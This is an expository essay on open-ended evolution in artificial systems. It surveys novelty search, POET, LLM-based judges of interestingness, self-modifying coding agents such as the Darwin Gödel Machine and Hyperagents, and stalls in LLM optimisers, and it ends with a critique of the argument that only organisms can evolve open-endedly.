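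Removing the designer's criterion completely wouldn't solve the problem. Taylor expects that if organisms defined their own evaluation function throughout, there would be no objective standard of fitness, and the system would produce little more than a stream of random individuals.

### Rewarding difference

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried a less drastic change in "Abandoning Objectives" (2011). They wanted a simulated robot to find its way through a maze. The usual method scores each robot by how close it gets to the goal, but in a maze the route may lead away from the goal at first, while a dead end may finish right beside it. Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, novelty search, ignores the goal when it selects:

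1. It lets each robot drive and records where the robot ends up.
2. It compares that point with those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. It gives more offspring to robots whose end points are far from their nearest neighbours.
4. It adds sufficiently unusual end points to the archive and repeats the process.

The novelty of a robot with behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

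$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

If $k$ is 3 and the nearest end points are 2, 4 and 9 units away, the novelty is their average, 5. As the archive fills up, familiar dead ends score lower, and robots have to end up somewhere else to score well.

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a 2025 survey, takes this work as evidence that progress can come from prioritising new behaviour over explicit objectives, and suggests adapting such ideas to scientific research.

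The designer still chooses how to measure the distance between behaviors, however. Lehman and Stanley compared only end points, so a robot that drove straight to a spot counted the same as one that circled the maze first. End points suit an enclosed maze because a search that keeps finding new ones eventually finds the goal. When they removed part of the outer wall, robots could score as novel by ending up in new places outside, and the method rarely found the goal.

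This choice also limits how many points the archive can hold. Suppose the floor measures 100 by 100 units and the archive accepts only points at least 10 units from all the others. Discs of radius 5 centred on the points can't overlap, and they all fit within a square of 110 by 110. Dividing the square's area by that of one disc, $12{,}100 / 78.5$, gives a limit of at most 154 points. The networks that control the robots might keep growing for ever, but once the archive was full, the search could record nothing new. A richer description, such as the whole route, would raise the limit but also reward many pointless detours.

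### Tasks and solvers that change together

If evolution stops because the task is fixed, the designer can let the tasks evolve too. Hughes and colleagues summarise four conditions that Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, their evolution must create new ways of meeting it, they must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit their potential complexity.

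Under a minimal criterion, any organism that meets a threshold can reproduce, and exceeding it brings no further advantage, so many different ways of meeting it can survive together. Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied this to mazes and robots in 2017. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. These rules stayed the same, but what it took to meet them depended on which mazes and robots were around.

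POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The algorithm creates new courses by adding wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground to existing ones. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. Each walker trains on its own course. The algorithm periodically tests the walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another performs better there.

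These transfers matter because skills learned on one course can be useful on another. Some walkers eventually mastered courses that direct training from scratch couldn't solve. Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer, but only for a while. The designers described courses by a handful of quantities, so POET must level off once the walkers can handle every terrain those quantities allow.

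In 2020 Wang and colleagues tested a version of POET that generated terrain with small evolving networks, which enlarged the space of possible tasks. They counted the courses that were new when they appeared and were later solved. For the original POET, this count levelled off. The larger task space postponed the plateau, and the new version's count was still rising when the run ended.

A similar limit affected AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds. Hughes and colleagues estimate that it began to gain new abilities more slowly after about a month of training. A larger network and more tasks had each made AdA generalise further, so neither network size nor the number of tasks explains the slowdown by itself.

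### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

Another problem with a large space of tasks is that an agent can keep making measurable progress on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune addressed this with OMNI, a program that tells a language model which tasks an agent can already do and asks which others would be interesting. It then trains the agent on the interesting tasks where the agent is also likely to make progress. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to write the code for new tasks.

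Hughes and colleagues think language models can judge what is interesting because they have absorbed human ideas of it from human text. They describe such a judge as a proxy for the human observer, placed inside the system. It can reject the fourth piece of wood as trivial without a programmer defining triviality. But if the model's weights stay fixed, its standard for what is interesting stays largely fixed too. For example, a model trained only on the mathematics of 1800 might well have rejected non-Euclidean geometry as a mistake.

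### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a programming agent work on itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical idea behind the name, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries out each change:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and few working offspring.
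2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of tasks and gets a score.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive started with one simple agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had gained better editing tools and methods such as trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

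Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, an agent scored lower than its parent. A method that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, one bad change made later improvement harder. When they stopped the agents from improving the part that made the changes, progress soon tapered off. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not been tested on before, so its improvements weren't limited to SWE-bench.

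The phrase "open-ended evolution" in the paper's subtitle describes the use of an archive better than the result. The designers fixed the language model, the rules for choosing parents and the benchmark. If an agent solved every task on the benchmark, there would be no higher score to select for. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that true open-ended processes aren't tied to a single objective, and they leave open whether longer runs would bring further gains.

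One fixed part of the DGM is the hand-written procedure by which each agent decides what to change about itself. In *Hyperagents*, a successor to the DGM, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable as well. They evolved agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing rewards for a simulated robot, then moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems.

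| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| The evolved task-solver only | 0.100 |
| The evolved improvement procedure only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

So the agents had learned fairly general ways to improve, such as keeping records of past results and plans. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain is less impressive than it looks.

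Longer runs added little. When the improvement procedure could also keep changing during the run, 200 rounds starting from the transferred agents ended at 0.640, and 200 rounds starting from the original agent ended at 0.610. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Another run, which started with a human-designed grader, reached 0.700, so the benchmark's ceiling can't explain why the other runs ended where they did.

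*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues claim less for Hyperagents. They say their results don't yet establish unbounded improvement, and they list the fixed tasks, selection of parents and evaluation among the limitations. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the search chooses which agents to develop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides evolution by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants.

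### Searches that stall with room to spare

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a search that levelled off while improvement was still possible. A language model repeatedly modified the code that trains another model, aiming to reduce the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. After three breakthroughs, about 500 further experiments brought only small refinements, and the search ended near 0.956 bits per byte. A second system added a statistical model that estimated how good each untried change would be and how uncertain that estimate was. It reached 0.934 with the same kind of processor and the same five-minute training runs. Both systems used the same criterion, so the criterion did not cause the first search to stall. *Large Discovery Models* attributes the stall to poor judgement of where to search next, since the first system had no shortage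 of proposals.

A search can also be misled by its own history. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) applies Bayes's rule to methods that show a language model its earlier attempts. If $A^*$ is the best algorithm and $C$ is the accumulated history, then

$$\frac{P(A^* \mid \text{task}, C)}{P(A^* \mid \text{task})} = \frac{P(C \mid \text{task}, A^*)}{P(C \mid \text{task})}$$

If the history is a fifth as probable given the best algorithm as it is in general, reading it makes the model a fifth as likely to write that algorithm. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, two such methods did worse than the model without history and failed to improve. The effect may be smaller in stronger models. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) adds that a bad line of search can keep producing the poor results it predicts, so nothing prompts the optimiser to revise its principles.

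Asking for more novelty doesn't reliably help. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found almost no relation between how novel a model's solutions were and how good its final result was. Successful searches tended to make frequent small improvements. This is compatible with the maze experiments, where new end points gradually covered the floor, because a language model can vary its output in many ways that have nothing to do with solving the problem.

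In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a topic. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began, and it varied less than in Reddit discussions between people matched by topic and length. None of thirteen kinds of intervention reliably helped. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ more from one another, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. The conversations had no task, test or selection, so the results are weak evidence about evolutionary search, but they suggest that a language model needs something outside itself to keep exploring.

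### The argument that only organisms can do it

Some critics think no amount of redesign will help. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only organisms can drive truly open-ended evolution, so that attempts to produce it with algorithms "are doomed to fail". Their argument depends on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that something presents to an agent with particular goals and abilities. In outline:

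1. Open-ended evolution requires agents that keep finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that its formal description already contains.
4. So an algorithm can't find truly new affordances, even if it controls a robot.
5. Organisms can, because they maintain themselves and so have goals that make some things useful to them.

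The second step draws on an example from Roli and Kauffman's *Emergence of Organisms* (2020). A screwdriver can turn screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and do indefinitely many other things. No algorithm could list all these uses or keep supplying the next one. But in a simulator, programmers have specified every property of the screwdriver, so its uses follow from the code. Building real robots isn't enough to escape this limit if designers choose all the sensors and actuators. For example, someone designing a floor-sweeping robot would be unlikely to add a thermometer and a laser pointer in case they proved useful.

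*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) extends the argument to language models. Jaeger distinguishes small worlds, where every problem is well defined, from the large world of organisms, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. An algorithm's world consists of its instructions, its data and its computational environment. Its goals come from the people who made it, even when those goals are as vague as "complete this text". Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

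The second step is plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. An agent can find a new use for a screwdriver without being able to list all the others, as people often do. Similarly, Kurt Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else, but a simple program can keep proving new theorems forever.

Roli and colleagues could answer that those theorems were already implicit in the axioms, whereas a new use for a screwdriver isn't implicit in any description of it. This is their best point, and it applies to closed simulations. But it concerns the space in which a program operates, and an algorithm connected to the physical world isn't confined to its designer's description. An ordinary genetic algorithm set the switches in Layzell's apparatus, and the circuit board's copper tracks acquired a new use as an aerial. A critic who credits the hardware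 rather than the algorithm should compare an organism with the whole apparatus, not with the algorithm alone.

Roli and Kauffman also exclude cases in which evolution exploits a bug in a simulator, arguing that these only reveal the designer's incomplete knowledge. By that reasoning, it's unclear why a designer's inability to foresee every use of a screwdriver should matter so much in the physical world.

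The critics' view implies that a machine's actions don't arise from the history of its own organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights record such a history. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines have no past of their own, but it doesn't answer the fifth step, which concerns self-maintenance. For that step the critics rely on the enactive account, which supports the claim that self-maintenance is one source of goals much better than the claim that it is the only source.

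### What runs out first

The critics are right that designers fix the criterion in most of these systems. But this does not mean the systems must reach a limit, because what a fixed criterion requires can change, and some fixed requirements can never be met once and for all.

In rock-paper-scissors, the rule for winning never changes. The average result of each choice (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) still depends on what everyone else is playing:

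| Population | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rock, 10% paper, 30% scissors | +0.2 | **+0.3** | −0.5 |
| 10% rock, 60% paper, 30% scissors | −0.3 | −0.2 | **+0.5** |

Paper does best in the first population, but once paper becomes common, scissors does best. Selection under this rule could continue forever without settling, but it would produce nothing new, because the game has only three choices. Tierra's competition worked in much the same way, with far more possible programs but an impoverished environment.

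Some fixed criteria can be met in new ways without end. For example, a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, but a machine rewarded for each new theorem would never run out of theorems to prove. Most would be trivial unless something selected the interesting ones.

Changing the goals doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. An agent on a 6 × 6 grid that chose a different square to reach each day would run out of squares in 36 days. If each goal were a set of squares to visit, the agent would have $2^{36}$ (about 69 billion) goals, but few people would find the billionth more interesting than the thousandth.

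A plateau can therefore have several causes, which look different and call for different remedies:

| What sets the limit | What an experimenter would see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | New variants still appear, but the best ones all tie | Harder tests, or tests that evolve |
| The space of possible forms and tasks | Variation keeps producing forms or tasks that have appeared before | A richer medium, or access to the physical world |
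| The sensors | Situations that need different actions give identical readings | New sensors, or actions that reveal the difference |
| The judge of novelty | The system keeps changing in ways that its measure ignores or wrongly rewards | A different measure, or a judge that goes on learning |

The search can also stall before it reaches any of these limits, as it did in the training-code experiment. Researchers can find the cause most reliably by changing one thing and seeing whether novelty resumes. In POET, it resumed with richer terrain. For self-modifying agents, researchers could separately test two changes, replacing the benchmark with tasks that adapt to the agents and giving the same agents a stronger language model, and compare the results.

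The human observer is harder to replace. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles in a sensible order. The reader keeps learning until their memory is full. After that, they forget earlier material, such as what a derivative is, and find later articles, such as the one on the chain rule, harder to follow. Similarly, a machine would stop being open-ended for people if its discoveries became too complex for any person to learn from, even if another machine could still follow them.
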